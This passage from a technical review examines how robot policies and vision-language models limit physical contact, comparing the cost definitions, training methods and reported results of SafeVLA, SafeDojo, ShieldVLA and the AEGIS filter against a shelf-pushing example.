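Some relevant facts are also hard or impossible to see. Kumar and colleagues have their VLM account for the consequences of contact, so a cup of hot liquid gets a higher risk rating than an empty one. But in tests by Gao and colleagues, a VLM identified what was in a container only 35.1% of the time before extra training, slightly less often than if it had always given the most common answer. Training raised this to 83.3%, but a trained VLM still can't see what is inside an opaque mug with a lid.

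These results come from older models, and newer ones may do considerably better. Li and colleagues asked four VLMs to pick out obstacles that a robot could push or pass through. All of GPT-5's picks were correct, while about a quarter of the other models' picks were wrong. But Gemini 2.5 missed the fewest touchable obstacles. The test was also small. GPT-5's published scores are consistent with 14 correct picks and 3 misses among 30 obstacles. A model that was wrong in one pick out of ten would still get all 14 right 23% of the time.

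### When people disagree

Even an accurate VLM would need a standard to match, and people don't always agree on one. Gao and colleagues had three people label each example. All three agreed in 58.1% of cases, and at least two agreed in 93.7%. These figures cover all the properties in the study, including weight and material. People probably disagree more about acceptable contact, because it also depends on how much they value the object. For example, an owner may treasure a chipped mug that a visitor would consider worthless.

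Averaging the scores can hide a strong objection. If three members of a household rate a clay figure 2, 2 and 9, the average is 4.3, and IMPACT may push it. Using the highest rating protects the person who would mind most, but on a shared shelf it could put every object off limits and leave the robot unable to reach anything.

In the systems described here, engineers make much of this choice when they write the prompt, set the boundary between 5 and 6, and convert risk levels into numbers. LAPP gives the user a direct say, but the version of IMPACT that Ling and colleagues tested takes no instructions about which objects to avoid.

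Research on robots that touch people has gone further in adapting to individuals. For *PrioriTouch* (2025), 98 people rated how comfortable they would be with a care robot touching each of 37 regions of the body. The robot starts from these general preferences and refines them with feedback when it presses harder than a user likes. A shelf robot could similarly start from a VLM's scores and let the owner correct them, but the owner would have to do so before the first contact, because that contact might break something.

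The owner wouldn't need to rate every object. For the shelf, one instruction never to touch the glass would be enough. The planner could treat it as a hard constraint, as Kumar and colleagues recommend for objects that a robot must never disturb. The VLM would then score only the carton, and a wrong score would mean a dent or a failed attempt to fetch the jar.

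## Contact limits in learned robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no separate step for determining which contacts are allowed, so engineers have to build a limit on contact into the training or correct the model's commands afterwards. SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA build the limit into training, while a filter called AEGIS corrects the commands.

### What counts as a collision

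Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a mobile robot with an arm to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated homes, a benchmark they call Safety-CHORES. They charge for five kinds of event:

- The robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a narrow corner.
- It hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It damages fragile items near the object it is handling.
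- It makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on an edge, even indirectly.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

This is closer to a list of harms than a ban on contact, since sliding a sturdy carton across a shelf with nothing fragile nearby matches none of the five descriptions. But the simulator may penalize other things too. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of choosing among the candidate actions of SafeVLA policies, lists two more cost components, "robot" and "object".

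Each event adds a cost of 1 at the step where it happens, or at its last step if it spans several. The total therefore counts violations without measuring how bad they are. Each kind of cost has its own limit.

*SafeDojo* limits only contact with the obstacle that the experimenters put in the scene. A neural network estimates the probability of contact at every step, and a run's contact score is the average of its 16 highest estimates. The limit on the average score across runs is 0.2.

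*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The definition of an unsafe state differs between its tests. For a wheeled robot, each step inside a 60 cm-radius circle marking the obstacle has a cost of 1, and no physical collision takes place. For a robot arm, a vision-language model estimates from the camera image how close the arm is to a cylinder and whether the two overlap.

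| | SafeVLA | SafeDojo | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that costs | Five kinds of unsafe event | Contact with the obstacle | Coming too close to an obstacle, or touching it |
| Objects that count | Fragile, precarious and dangerous ones, and obstacles in corners and blind spots | The added obstacle | The obstacles; on Safety-CHORES, SafeVLA's categories |
| How cost adds up | 1 per violation, over the episode | Average of the 16 worst steps | Per step, over the episode |
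| Limit | One for each cost | 0.2, averaged over runs | A budget for the average episode, and a threshold for each action |

SafeDojo's limit permits some contact, but it favors a sharp strike over the slow push that suits the shelf scene. With perfect estimates, a run with three steps of contact has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, and a run with 16 or more has a cost of 1. At 20 steps per second, a slow push that moves the carton 3 cm lasts 30 steps and has a cost of 1. A sharp strike that moves it equally far takes one step and has a cost of 0.06. If every scene required moving the carton 3 cm, a robot that pushes slowly could succeed within the limit in at most one run out of five, while a robot that strikes could succeed every time.

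### Learning under several limits

Zhang and colleagues train with the Lagrangian method, giving each cost its own multiplier. If J_r is the average total reward and J_i the average total of cost i, they look for the policy parameters θ and multipliers λᵢ that solve

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_r + Σ λᵢJᵢ].

Li and colleagues note in their survey of VLA safety that this approach combines the task and the constraints in one training objective instead of adding a filter at deployment.

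The printed formula omits the limits, perhaps as shorthand. Taken literally, it sets every limit to zero, because a multiplier would keep rising as long as its cost was above zero. The trained policies do not reach zero cost on any of the three tasks. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the same kind of policy without safety constraints.

| Task | FLaRe: success | SafeVLA: success | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: cost |
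|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 83.58% less cost and 3.85% more success. The first figure is the fall in the sum of the three costs, and the last task accounts for two thirds of that fall. The safer policy still averages about eight violations per episode on that task. The gain in success is relative and equals about three percentage points.

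The robot evidently kept attempting the tasks despite the constraints. One likely reason is that it had learned the tasks by imitation before the costs applied, much as in Ni and colleagues' two-stage training. Another is that it could probably avoid most of the violations without losing the reward.

### Collisions in generated video

A learner that discovers the price of collisions by trial and error has to collide many times. Training a single SafeVLA policy on one group of simulated tasks produced 4,282 unsafe runs, according to *SafeDojo*. SafeDojo needs 750 recorded collisions for the same group, plus 750 collision-free runs, and does the rest of its practice in a world model, a program that generates the video a robot's camera would record if the robot made a given series of movements. Training works as follows:

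1. The policy proposes 16 runs from the same starting image, in chunks of eight movements.
2. The world model generates the video for each chunk.
3. One network estimates from the video whether the robot has completed the task. Another, much smaller, estimates the chance of contact at each of the eight steps from the situation before the chunk and the proposed movements.
4. The program compares the 16 runs and makes the better ones more likely.

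The comparison uses two scores for each run. Aʳ is the number of standard deviations by which the run's reward exceeds the group's average, and Aᶜ is the same for its cost. The combined score is

A = Aʳ − ηAᶜ,

where η is the multiplier. It starts at 0.2, and each update changes it by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the limit.

Suppose that, in a scene where the task requires contact, each imagined run either pushes through, with reward and cost both 1, or stays put, with both 0. Aʳ and Aᶜ are then identical, so the formula becomes A = (1 − η)Aʳ. Training favours pushing while η is below 1 and staying put once it is above 1, as in the earlier Lagrangian example. If nearly every run pushes, η rises by about 0.04 per update and passes 1 after about 20 updates, while SafeDojo trains for 20 to 100 updates.

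In the published tests, a moderate multiplier worked best. On one task, a starting value of 0.2 gave 74% success and 58% safe success, meaning success without touching the obstacle. A starting value of 0.6 lowered these rates to 36% and 26%.

Across 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target, safe success averaged 53.25% for SafeDojo, 45% for SafeVLA's method and 39% for a policy that only imitated collision-free demonstrations. When the obstacle was elsewhere along the route, a layout absent from training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly equal at 49.6% and 49.5%. On a physical arm with a box in the way, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 70% of 50 trials and SafeVLA in 36%. The imagined practice thus helped outside the simulator, although each task had only ten trials.

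The paper acknowledges that 0-or-1 collision labels don't capture contact force. A robot trained on these labels learns whether it will touch the obstacle but not how hard.

### Which states can still be kept safe

A gripper moving towards the glass at high speed may still be 1 cm away and already unable to stop. Its present margin is positive, but a collision is inevitable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, deals with this by giving each state a value based on the worst moment still to come. If ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, the value is

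V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ),

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. A positive value means that some way of continuing keeps the robot safe throughout. A negative value means that every continuation leads to a violation.

Tayal and Nambi train a network, the safety critic, to estimate this value for each combination of camera image and action. If the critic rates the policy's action above a threshold, training improves only task performance, with no penalty for risk. Otherwise, training ignores the task and adjusts the action to raise the safety value. SafeVLA penalizes risk wherever it occurs, which Tayal and Nambi argue makes a policy too cautious even where it is in no danger.

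The critic needs a margin for every image. To produce it, a VLM answers a fixed set of questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. The program computes a weighted sum of the answers and calibrates it using only whether anything unsafe happened in each run. The finished policy runs without the VLM or the critic.

In the results below, success means reaching the goal without any violation.

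| Simulated test | SafeVLA: success | ShieldVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among round obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled indoor robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average gain of 0.13 in success and an average reduction of 57% in cost. The gain matches their table, but the cost reduction calculated from the table is 47% if every test counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together first. Cost fell in all five tests. Much of the gain in success seems to come from the gate, since the same critic used as an ordinary penalty gave the wheeled robot only 33% success.

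In a second comparison, Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded margin with a 0-or-1 signal for whether a collision had occurred. The arm's success rate fell from 45% to 25% and its cost from 3.5 to 1.2, which suggests that it became safer mainly by attempting less. The wheeled robot changed in the same way. But in the fetching task, the 0-or-1 signal raised success from 49% to 60%, so a graded margin isn't always better.

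On the shelf, a critic trained on closeness and contact would behave much like a barrier filter. The arm's starting position has a positive value because standing still is safe, but pushing into the gap has a negative value because the gripper has to touch the carton. The gate would therefore train the robot to stop in front of the gap, no matter how gently it could have pushed.

### AEGIS and the strongest case for avoidance

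The best evidence for avoiding every collision comes from AEGIS, an add-on for existing VLA models presented in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It needs no retraining, and its calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

AEGIS shows a VLM the scene and the instruction and asks it to name the most critical obstacle. A detection program finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points. The system then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and represents the end-effector (the gripper and its mounting) with another. The filter applies the usual barrier condition to the distance between the two ellipsoids, with α set to 10 per second, so at 1 cm from the obstacle's ellipsoid the gripper may approach at up to 10 cm per second.

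Hu and colleagues prove that the end-effector will never hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it, the VLM has named the right object, and the two ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the end-effector. The theorem does not cover the forearm, the elbow or any other object in the scene. Its assumptions are also hard to meet in practice. AEGIS removes stray measurements by discarding the fifth of the points farthest from the cloud's centre, but some of these may belong to the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to such perception errors and some to the unprotected arm.

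The paper introduces SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 existing tabletop tasks, and tests the filter on it. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the robot's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The underlying model is π0.5.

| | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves without rotating: collision-free | 18.7% | 77.9% |
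| Gripper moves without rotating: success | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Full control: collision-free | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Full control: success | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose along with safety because collisions interfered with the task. Without the filter, the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, or it got stuck. *SafeDojo* similarly reports that removing the safety constraint from its training lowered the success rate. On a crowded table, a robot may therefore do better by avoiding contact even when the contact itself is acceptable.

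The gain depends on the task and the model. In tasks with two objects to place, full control with AEGIS raised the collision-free rate from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as high above the table, and the model fails to recover.

*SafeDojo* also tested AEGIS on OpenVLA-OFT, a different model already trained on collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target, the average collision-free rate rose from 64% to 81.5%, but success fell from 52% to 32% and safe success from 39% to 28.5%. In one task the filtered robot avoided the obstacle in all 50 episodes but never completed the task, so a robot can have a high collision-free rate without doing its job. A filter seems to help most when the underlying model collides often.

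On the shelf, AEGIS's behavior would depend on which obstacle the VLM selects. If it selects the glass, the filter protects the glass and lets the model push the carton, as the owner would want. But the VLM selects for likely obstruction, not fragility, so it may select the carton. The gripper could then reach the jar only by pushing the glass, and the filter would not prevent this.

The ellipsoids also make the gap appear narrower than it is. The smallest ellipsoid around a box extends well beyond the box's flat sides, by 3.3 cm for a carton with a half-width of 4.5 cm. The ellipsoid around the gripper in SafeLIBERO is 12 cm across at its narrowest. A filter that enclosed every object this way could make contact seem unavoidable in scenes where the real gripper would fit.

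### Do the test scenes require contact?

Most SafeLIBERO layouts plausibly have a collision-free route, since the objects stand on an open table and the robot usually works from above. Hu and colleagues do not claim that every layout has one.

The results in *SafeDojo* give a lower bound on the share of layouts with a collision-free route, since a collision-free success proves that such a route existed. At least one method had some collision-free successes in each of the 32 combinations of task and obstacle position. The best method's rate of collision-free success in each combination averages 57% across the combinations, so if all methods faced the same layouts, at least 57% of the layouts have a collision-free route. The bound is weakest for a two-mug task with the obstacle in the path, where the best method's rate was 14%. The remaining failures could be due to blocked routes or poor policies.

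Safety-CHORES allows a similar estimate. In the picking task, SafeVLA succeeded in 92.8% of episodes, with an average cost of 0.372. Each violation adds 1 to the cost, so at most 37.2% of episodes had a violation, and at least 55.6% succeeded without one. In ShieldVLA's tests, the best policies reached the goal without a violation in 68% of navigation tasks and 60% of fetching tasks. These successes may include harmless contact that the benchmark doesn't count as a violation.

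In the test with the arm and the cylinder, Tayal and Nambi deliberately exclude scenes where contact is necessary. They choose each target so that a collision-free path to it exists.

If every SafeLIBERO layout has a free route, a perfect policy would score 100% on both success and avoidance. The benchmark is then a fair test of obstacle avoidance, but it can't show whether AEGIS or SafeDojo would work on a shelf with no contact-free route. The higher success rate with AEGIS also isn't evidence against the need for contact in such cases, because the filter removed collisions that the robot didn't need.

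If some layouts have no contact-free route, no method can reach 100% safe success, and the benchmark counts a careful push in those layouts as a failure. Running a motion planner that can prove infeasibility on each layout would show whether any such layouts exist, although these proofs are still hard to compute for a seven-joint arm.

### How an average hides rare damage

Suppose a dented carton counts as 1 unit of damage, a broken glass counts as 100, and the limit is an average of 1 unit per run. One robot dents a carton every time it fetches the jar. Another never dents a carton but breaks a glass in one run out of a hundred. Both average exactly 1 unit per run, so both meet the limit.

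| | Careless with cartons | Occasionally breaks a glass |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Worst run in 100, on average | 1 | 100 |
| Glasses broken in 1,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| Average cost if every accident costs 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that a 0-or-1 cost makes the problem worse, because the robot that breaks glasses now looks a hundred times safer. Testing may also miss the problem, since this robot has a 61% chance of breaking nothing in 50 test runs, the number SafeLIBERO uses for each scenario.

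SafeDojo's cost is based mainly on the worst steps within each run, but it is then averaged over runs. On one task, the average cost predicted in the imagined videos was 0.10, half the limit, yet the robot touched the obstacle in 28% of the test episodes. SafeDojo states that meeting the limit in the imagined videos doesn't establish that the robot meets it in use.

ShieldVLA's value measures the worst moment of a run, but its training rule averages over the states that might follow an action. Suppose a push leaves the margin at +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and topples the glass in the other, for a margin of −10. The average is 0.89, which is positive, so the gate accepts the push. This averaging matters little in a simulator where the same push always has the same result, but on a real shelf, unknown friction and weight make the result uncertain.

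An engineer could limit the probability of a severe event, for example to one toppled glass in 1,000 runs, or limit the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. The two robots in the example score 1 and 100 on the second measure. Both limits take many runs to verify. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that a robot topples the glass in fewer than one run in 1,000.

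### Costs that permit a careful push

SafeVLA's mathematics already allows a separate limit for each kind of harm. For the shelf, an engineer could replace the collision cost with costs for force, displacement and tilt that depend on the object. The values below are proposed and have not been tested.

| A cost of 1 applies if | Carton | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Force exceeds | 5 N | 0 N |
| Displacement exceeds | 5 cm | 5 mm |
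| Tilt exceeds | 10° | 2° |

If a robot slides the carton 3 cm with a force of 2 N and never touches the glass, every cost is now zero, so the run is permitted even under limits of zero. The earlier bound on success no longer applies, because it assumed that every success in a contact-necessary scene has a cost of at least 1. Separate limits also stop the robot from using its whole allowance to topple the glass.

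Researchers have begun to measure these harms separately. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined existing benchmarks using limits that include 200 N for contact force, 5 mm for movement of a non-target object and 15° for tilt of a carried object. Fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes.

The system drops a rule when the task requires breaking it. For example, it drops the tilt rule when a robot has to tip a bottle to put it in a wine rack. The same principle could excuse a necessary push of the carton, but the exemption would have to apply to the carton alone, because dropping the displacement rule for the whole shelf would also remove it for the glass.

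The thresholds would also need to change. Fan and colleagues took 200 N from a safety standard for contact between robots and people. This force is a hundred times what slides the carton and nearly eight times Brouwer and colleagues' 26 N limit. Fan and colleagues' severity score, which runs from 0 to 1, reaches its maximum for displacement at 10 mm, so a 3 cm push scores as badly as a fall to the floor.

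Other benchmarks grade harm more finely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) scores force as the allowable force minus the measured force and starts penalizing in a warning zone just before the limit. OopsieVerse, as Fan and colleagues describe it, converts forces, heat and spills into damage to each object's "health", using hand-chosen settings for each object. This is close to what the shelf task requires, since a carton and a glass could lose health at different rates.

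Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to train π0.5 with preference optimisation, which makes a preferred example of behaviour more likely than a rejected one. In one group of tabletop tasks, the share of episodes that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. So training on separate thresholds for force and displacement can work, at least with these lenient limits. The experiment set no limit on the average or worst force, and its labels were pass or fail.

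A Lagrangian learner using the proposed costs would respond slowly to rare events. Suppose a robot topples the glass in 1% of runs and the limit is 0.1%. With SafeDojo's update rule, the multiplier would rise on average by 0.05 × 0.009, or 0.00045, per update. After 100 updates it would have risen by only 0.045, which would hardly change the policy. An engineer could start with a much higher multiplier for toppling, or train on more scenes in which the glass is easy to hit.

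SafeDojo's comparison within groups would also hide differences in severity. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a group of runs with forces between 1 and 2 N produces the same range of scores as one with forces between 10 and 20 N. A cost that is zero below the force limit would remove the problem for gentle pushes, but the program would still treat slight and gross violations alike when they occur in different groups.

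A filter can admit contact too, if its barrier measures force instead of distance. With h = F_max − F, where F is the contact force and F_max the limit, the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes

dF/dt ≤ α(F_max − F).

If the contact acts like a spring of stiffness k, pressing at speed v raises the force by kv per second, so the filter allows

v ≤ α(F_max − F)/k.

For the carton, suppose F_max is 5 N, α is 10 per second and the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, as before. The gripper may then make contact at up to 5 mm per second. The carton starts to slide when the force reaches 2 N, and the force stays at that level, so the gripper can continue at 3 mm per second and open the gap in ten seconds. If the carton jams against the wall, the force climbs towards 5 N and the permitted speed falls to zero. As with any force limit, the filter has to impose the low speed before the first touch.

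Jain and colleagues' controller limits how much each contact force may rise in one step, and this works on a conventional arm. AEGIS uses only distance, and a force barrier on a VLA model has only been proposed. A robot could use a force barrier for the carton and a distance barrier for the glass.

ShieldVLA's critic could learn from the same quantities. Its margin would be the smallest of the remaining force allowed on the carton, the remaining tilt allowed, and the distance to the glass, each divided by a suitable scale. A gentle push would then have a positive value, so the gate would let the robot learn it. This is also untested. The VLM could not supply the whole margin, because a photograph of a gripper against a jammed carton can look the same at 2 N as at 20 N. The force values would have to come from the simulator during training or from touch sensors on the robot.
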